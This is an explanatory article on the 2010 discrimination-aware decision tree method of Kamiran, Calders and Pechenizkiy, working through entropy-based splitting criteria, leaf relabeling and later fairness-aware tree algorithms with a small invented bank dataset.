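# Discrimination-aware decision tree learning: the 2010 method of Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy

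## The problem: learning from biased records without repeating the bias

Discrimination-aware decision tree learning is a method for training a decision tree, a common kind of prediction model, on records that reflect past discrimination, so that its predictions depend as little as possible on an attribute such as sex or ethnicity. Faisal Kamiran, Toon Calders and Mykola Pechenizkiy, of Eindhoven University of Technology, introduced it in *Discrimination Aware Decision Tree Learning* (2010). The paper is on pages 869 to 874 of the proceedings of the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining (ICDM), held in Sydney from 13 to 17 December 2010.

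Existing solutions cleaned the records first and then ran an ordinary learning program on them. Kamiran and colleagues had developed two ways of cleaning: massaging, which swaps the labels of a few borderline people, and reweighing, which makes some records count for more than others. In 2010 they changed the learning program instead. They altered the rule by which a tree chooses its splits and then changed the predictions of selected leaves, a step they called "leaf relabeling" in a technical report on the same work.

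### Classifiers and decision trees

A classifier is a model that assigns a label to a case based on its attributes. A learning program builds the model from training examples, which are cases whose labels are already recorded. The usual measure of quality is accuracy, the share of cases the model labels correctly in a test set not used for training.

Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, a later chapter on the group's methods, work with an invented bank that wants to attract rich customers. The bank takes the records of its current clients, labels each client + for a high income or − for a low one, and trains a classifier on the result. Prospective clients for whom the classifier predicts + get a special offer. The bank has ten records:

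| Row | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | native | university | board | + |
| 2 | m | native | high school | board | + |
| 3 | m | native | university | education | + |
| 4 | m | non-native | university | healthcare | + |
| 5 | m | non-native | none | healthcare | − |
| 6 | f | non-native | high school | board | − |
| 7 | f | native | university | education | − |
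| 8 | f | native | none | healthcare | + |
| 9 | f | non-native | high school | education | − |
| 10 | f | native | university | board | + |

A decision tree sorts people one question at a time. Each question, or split, divides a group into smaller groups, and a group that the tree does not divide further is a leaf. A new person starts at the top, follows the answers down to a leaf, and receives the majority label of the training examples there.

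To choose the questions, the program needs a measure of how mixed a group is. One such measure is entropy. If a share p of the group has the label + and the rest have −, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when everyone in a group has the same label and 1 bit when half the group has each of two labels. The information gain of a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the groups after it, weighted by group size. The program tries every available split and chooses the one with the largest gain.

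Six of the bank's ten clients have the label + and four have the label −, so the initial entropy is 0.971. A split on ethnicity produces a group of natives with five + and one − (entropy 0.650) and a group of non-natives with one + and three − (entropy 0.811). The weighted average is 0.715, a gain of 0.256. Splits on sex and on having a university degree each gain only 0.125, so the tree splits on ethnicity first. The 2013 chapter uses the Gini index instead of entropy and also ranks ethnicity above sex.

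Among the four non-natives, a second split on university degree separates the single + from the three −, which removes the remaining entropy in that branch. The tree now has three leaves, which predict + for natives, + for non-natives with a university degree, and − for other non-natives. It misclassifies one of the ten training rows, the woman in row 7. No classifier that ignores sex can do better on this table, because rows 3 and 7 have opposite labels but otherwise differ only in sex.

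### The discrimination score

The method needs a number for the discrimination in a set of records. The authors call the people with the advantaged value of the sensitive attribute the favored group and the others the deprived group; for the bank these are men and women. The discrimination score of a dataset is

(share of the favored group with the label +) − (share of the deprived group with the label +).

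Four of the five men in the table and two of the five women have a high income, so the score is 4/5 − 2/5 = 40%. The formula for a classifier is the same, but uses predicted labels instead of recorded ones and would normally be computed on a test set. On the ten rows above, the three-leaf tree gives + to four men and three women, so its score is 4/5 − 3/5 = 20%. A score of zero means both groups receive the positive label at the same rate, and a negative score means women receive it at a higher rate than men.

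Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, defend the choice of a plain difference by noting that it is the numerator of the test statistic in the ordinary test for comparing two proportions. The test indicates only whether a gap is likely to be real, while the difference also shows how large it is. They grant that a similar argument could be made for a ratio or an entropy-based measure.

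The task is then to learn a classifier with high accuracy and a low discrimination score. Kamiran and Calders add two conditions. The classifier should not use the sensitive attribute to make predictions, although the learning program may use it during training. The overall share of positive predictions should also stay close to the share of positive labels in the data, since a bank can give only a limited number of loans.

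The two goals conflict, and Kamiran and Calders calculate by how much in the simplest case. If a classifier starts by reproducing every recorded label, and its overall share of positive predictions must stay fixed, each percentage point removed from the discrimination score lowers accuracy by at least 2 × (share of the favored group) × (share of the deprived group) percentage points. With groups of equal size, as in the bank's table, this is half a point, so removing all 40 points of discrimination lowers accuracy by 20 points. One man's prediction has to change from + to − and one woman's from − to +, which makes two errors in ten.

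The example tree shows the same tension. Before its second split, it predicted + for natives and − for everyone else, which gave three men and three women the positive label. Its discrimination score was 0 and its accuracy was 80%. The second split raised the accuracy to 90% and the discrimination score to 20%.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Deleting the column for sex before training is not enough to remove the bias. Neither split in the three-leaf tree uses sex, yet the tree's predictions still favor men. Its second split separates out non-natives with a university degree, and the only such person in the table is a man.

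Real data contain many attributes that carry this kind of information. In the 2013 chapter, Kamiran and colleagues give the example of the German Credit dataset, a public file of loan applicants whose ratings correlate with age. Deleting age does not remove the correlation from a model's predictions, because other attributes, such as whether the applicant owns a home, are good predictors of age. An attribute that is not sensitive itself but is informative about a sensitive one is called a proxy. They compare the effect to redlining, the abolished practice by which banks drew a red line on a map around areas where they would not invest. A bank that refused loans by area could shut out a racial group without asking an applicant's race.

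In *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (ICDM 2011), Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders simulated 10,000 male and 10,000 female applicants to two university programs, medicine and computer science. Each applicant had a random test score from 1 to 100. In one scenario, the choice of program had no effect on admission, but men gained five points, women lost five, and everyone with an adjusted score above 70 was admitted. The researchers then trained a decision tree on the test score and the program, without gender. The tree did not discriminate when men and women chose the two programs equally often, but it did when their choices differed strongly, because the program then indirectly revealed gender.

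Deleting the proxies as well would stop this, but it would also remove useful information. A postal code, for example, may reveal race, but it also carries information about local property prices, which a lender has good reason to want. The law may not accept deletion as a defense either. Kamiran and Calders quote the Australian Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which also covers unfavorable treatment based on a characteristic that "appertains generally to persons of the sex" in question.

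### Differences that have an explanation

The discrimination score counts every difference between the groups as discrimination, whatever its cause. This is a serious weakness, and two of the method's three authors soon addressed it. In a 2011 paper with Žliobaitė, they list the decision tree method among earlier techniques that remove too much of the difference between groups.

The paper's main example is the Adult dataset, a set of census records often used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Women in it work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. The paper gives their annual incomes as 10.9 and 30.4 thousand dollars, but these figures are almost certainly the percentages of women and men who earn more than $50,000, since the gap of 19.5 matches the discrimination score of 19.45% that the 2013 chapter reports for the same data. Either way, part of the gap may come from the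 difference in working hours. If so, a classifier that forced equal outcomes for the two groups would treat men worse than women who work the same hours, which the paper calls reverse discrimination.

To separate the two parts they use an invented university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants:

| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
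| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Acceptance without bias | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Acceptance with bias | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |

Even without bias, the university accepts 36% of the men and 24% of the women, a score of 12%, only because more women apply to the harder program. Something similar happened at Berkeley in 1973, where graduate programs admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants overall, but a department-by-department comparison found a small bias in favor of women.

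With bias, the rates are 41% and 19%, and the score is 22%. Averaging each program's acceptance rates for men and women gives an estimate of its fair rate, which recovers the 20% and 40%. Applying those rates to everyone would produce a gap of 12 points, which is the explainable part. The remaining 10 points are called bad discrimination.

Using each program's overall acceptance rate as the average instead, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would shrink the bad part from 10 points to 6.4. Medicine's overall rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women and the university marked women down, so using it would make medicine look more selective than it is.

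The same calculation applies to the bank's table. Three of the five men and two of the five women have a university degree. If a degree counts as a legitimate reason for a higher income, it explains 6.7 of the 40 points and leaves 33.3 unexplained.

All of this depends on which attributes count as legitimate reasons, which cannot be determined from the data. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave that decision to the law or to experts in the field. In the Adult data, the attribute that records family relationship explains a large part of the gap, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife", so it is close to a proxy for sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues also assume that past bias affected the decision directly, not through the explanatory attribute. If employers had given women fewer hours because they were women, the calculation would count the resulting income gap as explained.

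The law sometimes rejects an explanation that the statistics support. Male drivers have more accidents, yet the European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that, from 21 December 2012, insurers could no longer charge women less. The simple score is the right one to use in such cases. The 2013 chapter still uses it and covers only situations where no other attribute justifies the difference.

### Accuracy against biased labels

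Accuracy, the other half of the trade-off, is also problematic because it measures agreement with the recorded labels, and the method starts from the suspicion that discrimination produced some of those labels.

The three-leaf tree predicts + for the woman in row 7, but her recorded label is −, so the tree's measured accuracy is 90%. Suppose she was labelled − only because she is a woman, and should have had the same label as the man in row 3. Then the tree is right about all ten people, and a classifier that reproduces the table perfectly is wrong about one. This reverses the ranking of the two models, and the ten rows alone are not enough to tell which ranking is correct.

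Kamiran and Calders concede that when the labels come from a biased process, insisting on high accuracy "may be debatable". They keep the measure because any substitute would require guessing which people have the wrong label, and would favor algorithms built on the same guess. They also describe a case in which the labels are sound. A borrower's family may help with the mortgage if the borrower loses a job. A bank cannot easily observe this support, but it may correlate with ethnicity, so a model that uses ethnicity predicts defaults better, though using it is still illegal. In that case, obeying the law makes the predictions worse, whereas in the case of row 7, lower measured accuracy may not mean worse predictions.

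Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) tried to measure the difference in *No evaluation without fair representation*. They began with student records in which the sexes had nearly equal results and treated those results as fair. In one set of experiments, they lowered the scores of one sex to create biased labels, trained models on these, and tested the models against the original labels. Several methods for reducing bias then improved both accuracy and fairness. They conclude that the trade-off between the two comes from testing on biased data, and they credit the 2010 decision tree paper with observing early on that both can rise together. They also cite it for using census data from periods with different levels of bias, which is one way to obtain a fairer test set.

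Datasets that contain both a fair and a biased label for each person would allow a more direct test of methods for learning from biased records, but they are scarce. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, built one from real records because simulated data are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions. Their experiments cover eight methods that alter either the training data or a finished model's predictions, but not the decision tree method. Their result also depends on the assumption that the original student grades were fair.

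The discrimination score of a classifier's predictions does not have this defect, because its formula does not use the recorded labels. But if the weaker members of the deprived group are missing from the test data, for instance because they never applied, those who remain are unusually well qualified, and the score makes the classifier look fairer than it is.

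## Choosing splits by two information gains

An ordinary tree-learning program rates a split only by how well it separates people labeled + from people labeled −. In 2010 Kamiran and colleagues added a rating for how well the same split separates the favored group from the deprived group. For the bank, a good split then reveals a lot about income and little about sex.

Pereira Barata, Takes and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity*, restate the formulas of the 2010 paper. Suppose a split divides a set D of people into branches D₁, D₂ and so on. Its information gain about the class is

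IGC = H_C(D) − Σ (|Dᵢ| / |D|) × H_C(Dᵢ),

and its information gain about the sensitive attribute is

IGS = H_S(D) − Σ (|Dᵢ| / |D|) × H_S(Dᵢ).

Here H_C is the entropy of the class labels, H_S is the entropy of the sensitive attribute, |D| is the number of people in D, and the sums run over the branches. IGC is the ordinary information gain. IGS is the same calculation with "man" and "woman" in place of + and −. It is zero when every branch has the same mix of men and women, and highest when each branch contains only one sex. If sex is not one of the available splits, the program needs the column for sex only during training.

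### The difference, the ratio and the sum

Three formulas combine the two gains into a single number for ranking splits. The difference, IGC − IGS, subtracts the information a split gives about sex from the information it gives about the class. The ratio, IGC / IGS, is the information about the class per bit of information about sex. Both are high for splits that separate the classes without separating men from women. Pereira Barata and colleagues describe only these two. The sum, IGC + IGS, rewards a split for separating men from women, which makes sense only if the leaves are relabeled later.

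The bank's ten rows show how much the three can differ. To make the difference clearer, the table below adds an invented attribute, "part-time". It is true for every woman except the one in row 10 and false for everyone else, so it is a strong proxy for sex.

| Split | IGC | IGS | Difference | Ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.256 | 0 | 0.256 | undefined | 0.256 |
| University degree | 0.125 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 4.3 | 0.154 |
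| Part-time (invented) | 0.256 | 0.610 | −0.354 | 0.42 | 0.866 |

Part-time divides the + and − labels in the same proportions as ethnicity does, so ordinary information gain is equal for the two. The natives are three men and three women, and the non-natives are two of each, so splitting on ethnicity gives no information about sex. The part-time branch contains four women and no men, and the other branch contains five men and one woman. Subtracting the gain on sex from the gain on the label ranks ethnicity first and part-time last, while adding the two gains ranks part-time first.

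The choice of split strongly affects the predictions. A tree that stops after splitting on ethnicity has a discrimination score of 0. A tree that stops after splitting on part-time gives + to all five men and one of the five women, so its score is 80%, twice the discrimination in the records. Both trees classify eight of the ten people correctly.

The ratio is undefined for the best split in the table, because it divides by IGS, which is zero there. A program could treat such a split as infinitely good or add a small constant to the denominator. With either fix, the ratio, unlike the difference, can still be large for an almost useless split when IGS is very small. A split with an IGC of 0.001 and an IGS of 0.0001 has a ratio of 10 and would beat the split on university degree, which is over a hundred times as informative about income.

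### Why a low IGS does not guarantee a low discrimination score

The case for the difference rests on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone in a leaf receives the same prediction, so a tree can favor men only by sending a larger share of the men than of the women to leaves that predict +.
2. A split with an IGS of zero sends the same share of the men and of the women down each branch.
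3. If every split in a tree has an IGS of zero, then every leaf has the same mix of men and women, and both groups receive + at the same rate.
4. A tree whose splits all have a low IGS should therefore have a low discrimination score.

Steps 1 to 3 are correct for the training data, though the mix in each leaf may differ for new people. Step 4 is much weaker than it looks.

One reason is that entropy hardly changes near an even mix. A tree with only the split on university degree would predict + for three of the five men and two of the five women, which gives a discrimination score of 20%. Yet the split's IGS is 0.029 bits, less than a quarter of its IGC. For small gaps between groups of equal size, halving the gap cuts IGS to about a quarter, so the deduction shrinks faster than the discrimination it is meant to prevent.

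The program also scores each split using only the people who reach that point in the tree, while the discrimination score is calculated for the whole tree. After the split on ethnicity, one branch contains four non-natives. Splitting them on university degree has an IGC of 0.811 and an IGS of 0.311. The program makes this split because the difference, 0.500, is the highest of any split available there. It has then chosen the same two splits as it would with ordinary information gain, which produces the three-leaf tree, with a discrimination score of 20%, that the method was supposed to improve on.

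The program also chooses each split before the labels of the final leaves are known. Among the six natives, all three men and two of the three women have a high income. A split that completely separated these men from these women would have an IGS of 1 bit, the maximum, but both new leaves would still predict +, so the discrimination score would not change. IGS is also equally high whether a split moves men or women into a leaf that predicts +, although in a tree that already favors men, giving + to more women would lower the score.

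Nanfack (2022), in *Constraint Enforcement on Decision Trees and its Application to Global Explainability*, sees this as a general weakness of growing trees one split at a time. Algorithms that work this way never optimize a goal for the whole tree, so researchers who want the whole tree to meet a condition often correct it after growing it. Kamiran and colleagues also did this, and found that the new splitting rule achieved little without the correction.

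### Later splitting rules

The closest successor is almost the same rule. Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018), in *Fair Forests*, score a split by

G_fair = G_label − G_protected,

where the two terms are the gains about the label and about the sensitive attribute. They use Gini impurity instead of entropy. For a group in which the possible values have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, this is 1 − Σ pᵢ², which they divide by its largest possible value so that it always lies between 0 and 1. With two classes and two groups, the division only doubles both gains and cannot change the ranking. The rule is then the 2010 difference with another measure of impurity, and on the bank's table it gives 0.327 for ethnicity and −0.340 for part-time. Raff and colleagues nevertheless wrote that nobody had yet developed a way to grow fair decision trees. They cite Kamiran and Calders's 2009 work on changing labels in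 the data, but evidently missed the tree paper of the following year.

Their real additions are support for sensitive attributes that are numerical, such as age, or have more than two values, and the use of the rule in random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. They report practically zero discrimination for forests grown with the rule. This is not strong evidence for the rule, because they also found that forests grown without it were fairer than single trees. Single trees grown with the rule still showed some discrimination.

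Zhang and Ntoutsi (2019), in *FAHT*, objected to measuring discrimination indirectly, through the entropy of the sensitive attribute. They designed a tree that learns from a continuous stream of records, and replaced IGS with a "fairness gain", the fall in the discrimination score that a split brings:

FG = |Disc(D)| − Σ (|Dᵢ| / |D|) × |Disc(Dᵢ)|.

Disc is the discrimination score of the recorded labels in a set of people, and FG measures how much a split reduces it. The "fair information gain" combines FG with the ordinary information gain, IGC. It equals IGC × FG, or IGC if FG is zero. The two quantities are multiplied because they may be on different scales, and one could dominate the other in a sum. Multiplication also gives a negative score to any informative split that increases discrimination.

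This is more direct than IGS, but it measures discrimination inside the branches, while a tree's predictions discriminate between branches. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) points out that the predictions within a single leaf always have a discrimination score of zero, because everyone there gets the same label. A split can therefore reduce the gap inside each branch just by turning it into a gap between the branches.

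In the bank's table, the split on university degree has a fairness gain of 0.067, which equals the 6.7 points of the gap that a degree can explain. When the two groups are equally large and the gap has the same direction in every branch, the fairness gain is exactly the part of the gap that the splitting attribute explains, in the sense of Žliobaitė and colleagues. The formula counts this part as a gain for every attribute, including proxies that no court would accept as a reason.

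In the extreme case, the part-time proxy, the part-time branch contains no men, so its discrimination score is undefined. If that branch counts as zero, the split has a fairness gain of 0.28, although a tree that stopped after it would have a discrimination score of 80%. Ethnicity has a fairness gain of 0, but its fair information gain is higher than the part-time proxy's (0.256 against 0.072) only because of the special rule for zero. Since fairness gain cannot exceed 1, multiplying by it usually lowers a split's score, so a split that reduces discrimination slightly can score lower than one that does not reduce it at all.

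Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Online Decision Trees with Fairness*, smoothed the formula to IGC × e^(γ × UFG), where γ sets the weight of fairness and UFG is the fairness gain without the weighting by branch size. A split with a UFG of zero keeps its ordinary score, and a positive UFG raises the score. This removes the oddity at zero, but also the protection that the oddity happened to give in the example. With γ = 1 and the same treatment of the branch without men, part-time scores 0.313 and ethnicity 0.166, so the program would choose part-time, the proxy.

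Zhang and Zhao describe one example in which the original fair information gain did better on real data. On the Adult census records, the ordinary program split first on capital gains, which are a strong sign of high income but are more often large for men. The fair version split first on age. Zhang and Zhao attribute this choice to income rising with age and experience for both sexes.

Pereira Barata and colleagues changed the measure in a way that deals with the flatness of entropy. Their rule, SCAFF, uses the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score from the tree than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting half. A person's score is the share of + in their leaf. The rule is

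SCAFF = (1 − Θ) × AUC_Y − Θ × AUC_S,

where AUC_Y compares people with the labels + and −, AUC_S compares the two sensitive groups, and Θ is a weight between 0 and 1. An AUC_S of 0.5 means that the scores do not favor either group. For a split into two branches, AUC_S rises in direct proportion to the gap between the groups, so small gaps keep their weight. The split on university degree, with its IGS of only 0.029, has an AUC_S of 0.6 on a scale from 0.5 to 1.

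The program makes a split only if it raises SCAFF. For the troublesome split of the four non-natives, AUC_Y rises from 0.5 to 1 and AUC_S from 0.5 to 0.75, so any Θ above two-thirds blocks it, whereas the 2010 rule has no parameter like Θ. Pereira Barata and colleagues compared SCAFF with the 2010 difference and ratio and with fair information gain, using forests of 500 trees on five combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. SCAFF generally gave the best combination of performance and fairness, though they measured both by AUC, which their own rule optimizes.

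At the University of Kent, Bagriacik and Otero (2024), in *Multiple fairness criteria in decision tree learning*, argued that no single measure of fairness is enough. Their program, Fair-C4.5, rates each attribute by information gain and by four fairness measures:

- the discrimination score
- the ratio of the two groups' positive rates
- whether similar people get the same label
- whether the sensitive attribute changes the outcome for people who are otherwise alike

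It then ranks the attributes on each measure, with 1 as the best rank, which avoids the problem of different scales. In one version the program chooses the attribute with the lowest value of

(rank on information gain) × (average rank on the four fairness measures).

Another version excludes attributes whose fairness ranks add up to more than a set limit. A third chooses attributes by information gain and uses the fairness measures only to break ties.

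On the Adult data with sex as the sensitive attribute, the standard program C4.5 had a discrimination score of 18.0% and an accuracy of 85.0%. Multiplying the ranks lowered these to 8.8% and 83.1%, and the version with a limit gave 13.3% and 82.3%. Breaking ties had no effect on the score. On admissions data from a Brazilian university, where C4.5's score was 28.8%, none of the three versions changed it by as much as half a percentage point. Across all 23 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, the version with a limit had the best average rank on the discrimination score, but its advantage over C4.5 was not statistically significant.

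Bagriacik and Otero also tested FFTree, which picks the most informative attribute among those that meet a fairness threshold, instead of penalizing unfair splits. Even with a fairly loose threshold, it found no acceptable first split in nine of the 23 cases, so it gave everyone the majority label. This treats everyone equally but doesn't help a bank find rich customers.

All these rules still judge a split by the people who reach it. Nanfack's own method evaluates the whole tree as it stands. For each candidate split, the program temporarily adds the split to the tree and measures every person's distance from the tree's decision boundary, which is where the predicted label changes. It then chooses the split with the lowest value of

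(average impurity of the branches) + λ × |correlation between the sensitive attribute and the distance|,

where λ sets the weight of fairness. A split that looks harmless in its own branch now counts against the tree if it worsens the overall imbalance. The program still cannot foresee later splits, and the correlation is only a stand-in for the discrimination score. It is also slow, because it has to recalculate the distances for every candidate. Optimizing the entire tree at once would remove the need to guess about later splits, and Aghaei and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2019, but Nanfack notes that it takes hours to produce good results.

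## Relabeling the leaves of a finished tree

While the tree is growing, a split's effect on the final discrimination score is uncertain because it depends on later splits. Once the tree is complete, each leaf's contribution to the score can be calculated from simple counts. Leaf relabeling keeps the splits and flips the predictions of selected leaves from + to − or from − to +.

### What each leaf adds to the score

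Everyone in a leaf gets the same prediction. The share of men who get + is therefore the sum, over the leaves that predict +, of each leaf's share of all men. The same holds for women. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

discrimination score = Σ d(ℓ), over all leaves ℓ that predict +,

where

d(ℓ) = (men in ℓ / all men) − (women in ℓ / all women).

Flipping a leaf from + to − removes d(ℓ) from the sum, and flipping it from − to + adds d(ℓ). A flip lowers the score if the leaf predicts + and contains a larger share of the men than of the women, or if it predicts − and contains a larger share of the women. The size of the change doesn't depend on which other leaves the program flips.

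A flip also costs accuracy. After a flip, a leaf is right about the minority of its training examples instead of the majority. The loss is

c(ℓ) = |number of + in ℓ − number of − in ℓ| / (number of people in the data).

In the 2013 chapter, Kamiran and colleagues apply this to the bank's three-leaf tree, which has a discrimination score of 20%, and set a target of 5%. The counts from the bank's ten rows are:

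| Leaf | Men | Women | Recorded labels | Prediction | Points off the score if flipped | Points of accuracy lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natives | 3 | 3 | five +, one − | + | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Non-natives with a university degree | 1 | 0 | one + | + | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Other non-natives | 1 | 2 | three − | − | 20 | 30 | 0.67 |

Flipping the second leaf reduces the score most per point of accuracy lost. It brings the score to 0 and lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%, so one flip is enough.

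The chapter gives a reduction of 10 points, not 20, for each of the last two leaves. This must be a mistake, since after the flip the tree gives + to three of the five men and three of the five women. The mistake does not change which leaf is flipped first, but it would change when the flipping stops. A program that used the printed figures would put the score at 10% after the first flip, still above the target, and would also flip the third leaf. The true score would then be −20% and the accuracy 50%.

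After the correct flip, both branches of the split on university degree predict −, so the split no longer affects the prediction and the program can remove it. Kamiran and colleagues describe relabeling in general as merging neighboring groups into larger, less discriminatory ones. Their technical report therefore presents it as part of pruning, the stage at which a program removes unneeded splits. But relabeling a leaf merges it with its neighbor only if the neighbor has the opposite label. If both predict +, flipping one creates a difference in treatment.

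### The knapsack problem and the greedy algorithm

The task is to reach the target at the lowest cost in accuracy. If r(ℓ) is the number of points that flipping a leaf takes off the score, and ε is the target, the program has to choose a set of leaves that minimizes

Σ c(ℓ), subject to (original score) − Σ r(ℓ) ≤ ε,

with both sums over the chosen leaves. Trying every set is rarely possible, because each additional leaf doubles the number of sets, and 30 leaves already have more than a billion.

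Qafari and van der Aalst (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Process Mining*, credit the 2010 paper with the observation that choosing which leaves to relabel is equivalent to the knapsack problem. In that problem, items have different weights and values, and the goal is to choose the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. Here, we first flip every leaf whose flip lowers the discrimination score, then choose which leaves to restore to their old labels. Restoring a leaf recovers some accuracy, which is its value, and brings back some discrimination, which is its weight. The weight limit is the amount of discrimination that can return before the score exceeds the target.

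In the bank's tree, flipping the labels of both leaves of non-natives lowers the discrimination score from 20% to −20%. The target is 5%, so the score can rise by 25 points. Restoring either leaf's old label raises it by 20 points, so only one can be restored. The method restores the leaf for non-natives without a degree, because that recovers 30 points of accuracy, while restoring the other leaf recovers only 10.

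According to Qafari and van der Aalst, the 2010 method uses a greedy algorithm, which always takes the option that looks best at the moment:

1. Calculate r(ℓ) and c(ℓ) for every leaf.
2. Discard the leaves whose flip would not lower the score.
3. Rank the rest by r(ℓ) / c(ℓ), the discrimination removed per unit of accuracy lost.
4. Flip the highest-ranked leaf that still has its old label, and subtract its r(ℓ) from the score.
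5. Stop if the score has reached the target. Otherwise, return to step 4.

The algorithm can lose more accuracy than necessary. Suppose the score has to fall by 10 points. Relabeling leaf A lowers it by 6 and loses 1 point of accuracy, while relabeling leaf B lowers it by 10 and loses 2. Leaf A gives the larger reduction per point of accuracy lost, 6 against 5, so the algorithm relabels it first. The score still has to fall by 4 points, so the algorithm relabels B too, losing 3 points of accuracy in total. Relabeling B alone would have been enough and would have lost only 2.

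However, the greedy solution's accuracy loss is never more than the best solution's loss plus the loss from the last leaf flipped, so in a tree with many small leaves the greedy solution is usually close to the best. Overshooting may matter more. In the example, the algorithm removes 16 points of discrimination instead of 10, so if the target was zero, the tree now favors women by 6 points.

Qafari and van der Aalst replaced the greedy step with dynamic programming, which considers the leaves one at a time and finds how to remove each possible amount of discrimination with the least loss of accuracy. They rounded the quantities to keep the calculation manageable, so the result is only approximately optimal. Even an exact solution would be optimal only for that tree, since different splits might allow a better one. *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees* (2019), in which Aghaei and colleagues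 optimize whole trees, reports that its approach removes discrimination with less loss of accuracy than such heuristics.

### Why the sum criterion can suit relabeling

The sum IGC + IGS is the oddest of the three splitting rules. According to *FairUDT* (Zahid, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which Kamiran co-authored, the 2010 work adopted it because it gave better results when combined with relabeling.

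The formula for d(ℓ) suggests why. If a leaf holds the same share of all the men as of all the women, its d(ℓ) is zero, so flipping it lowers accuracy without changing the discrimination score. In a leaf that contains only women, every person counts toward the change in the score. IGC − IGS favors splits that produce the first kind of leaf, so if the tree still discriminates, relabeling has few leaves that can reduce the discrimination much.

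When the two groups are equally large, the ratio that ranks the leaves is

r(ℓ) / c(ℓ) = 2 × |men in ℓ − women in ℓ| / |number of + in ℓ − number of − in ℓ|,

for any leaf whose flip lowers the score. The best leaves to flip therefore contain mostly one sex and a nearly even mix of labels. The IGS part of the sum encourages the first property, but the IGC part works against the second, because it rewards leaves in which everyone has the same label. A leaf made up entirely of women with the label − has a ratio of 2.

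In the tree that splits only on the invented part-time attribute, the part-time leaf contains four women, three of them labeled −. Flipping this one leaf to + lowers the discrimination score from 80% to 0 and the accuracy from 80% to 60%, so discrimination falls four times as much as accuracy.

This example does not show that the sum is the better rule. After the flip, the tree labels everyone +, so it is useless for choosing customers. The tree that splits only on ethnicity had a score of 0 and an accuracy of 80% without relabeling. Any advantage of the sum must come from larger trees, where the program can choose among many leaves.

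### Objections

The arithmetic is exact only for the data that supplied the counts. New people will be distributed over the leaves somewhat differently, and small leaves are especially unreliable. The ranking makes this worse, because a few unusual people can put a small leaf at the top. Kamiran and colleagues suggest relabeling until the tree is free of discrimination on a separate validation set. This is a better check than the training data, but it does not guarantee the score on new people.

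Bagriacik and Otero (2025), in *Fairness-Guided Pruning of Decision Trees*, show that relabeling can miss its target by a wide margin. They used tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set for a tree trained on the rest. On the Adult census records, with sex as the sensitive attribute and a target of 1%, the average score went from 14.5% to −6.8% and the accuracy fell from 84.5% to 73.0%. With age as the sensitive attribute, the score went from 17.9% to −43.5% and the accuracy fell to 39.8%, much worse than predicting a low income for everyone. The result was the same for all five targets between 0 and 4%, which suggests that the program flipped a leaf so large that the score overshot all of them.

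The discrimination score can jump because relabeling changes the prediction for everyone in a leaf at once, including people whose recorded label there was no reason to doubt. The stopping rule checks only whether the score is low enough, so it doesn't prevent the score from becoming strongly negative. Qafari and van der Aalst warn that the method can end up discriminating against the favored group.

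Relabeling can also change the total number of people labeled +, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to keep stable. Flipping the part-time leaf raised the number of special offers from six to ten, and the greedy algorithm has no step that prevents this.

The most serious objection is that relabeling can make other attributes serve as proxies for sex. A relabeled tree does not use a person's sex as an input, but the program chose which leaves to relabel by counting the men and women in them. If a leaf contains almost only women, changing its label is close to making a rule for women.

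Suppose the part-time tree has one more split, which separates out the full-time workers with no qualification. It predicts − for them and for part-time workers, and + for everyone else. Its score is 60% and its accuracy is 90%. The greedy algorithm flips the part-time leaf, which changes the score to −20% and the accuracy to 70%. All five women now get +, while a man needs at least a high school diploma. The woman in row 8 and the man in row 5 both work in healthcare and have no qualification, but only she gets the offer. It is hard to say that this tree treats men and women alike, though someone who believes that the records understate women's incomes may accept the difference as a correction.

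### Relabeling people instead of leaves

Zahid and colleagues criticize the 2010 method for a different reason. They call its way of measuring discrimination "terribly faulty" because d(ℓ) only counts how many men and women are in a leaf and ignores their recorded labels. If a leaf has equal shares of both groups, d(ℓ) is zero even when all the men in it have the label + and all the women have the label −.

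This is too harsh as a criticism of relabeling leaves. The tree gives everyone in that leaf the same prediction, so the leaf adds nothing to the discrimination score of the predictions. Zahid and colleagues want to measure discrimination in the records, among people the tree puts in the same leaf. That is a reasonable goal, but it requires changing the labels of individual people rather than of whole leaves.

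Their program, FairUDT, borrows from uplift modeling, a technique that marketers use to find the customers on whom a campaign has the most effect. The favored group takes the place of the customers who saw the campaign, and the deprived group the place of those who did not. The program chooses splits that make the two groups' recorded labels differ as much as possible within the branches, so the tree is a tool for finding discrimination instead of predicting income. In each leaf, the program then calculates

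disc(ℓ) = 2 × (share of the men in ℓ with + − share of the women in ℓ with +).

If the difference between the shares of men and women labeled + in a leaf exceeds a chosen threshold, the program equalizes the two shares. In a leaf where most people have the label +, it changes randomly chosen women from − to +. In a leaf where most have −, it changes randomly chosen men from + to −. An ordinary learning program then trains on the altered records.

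The natives in the bank's table show the difference between the two approaches. All three men and two of the three women have the label +, so disc(ℓ) is 0.67, although d(ℓ) is zero. FairUDT would change only the label of the woman in row 7. Relabeling the leaf would change all six predictions to − without changing the score.

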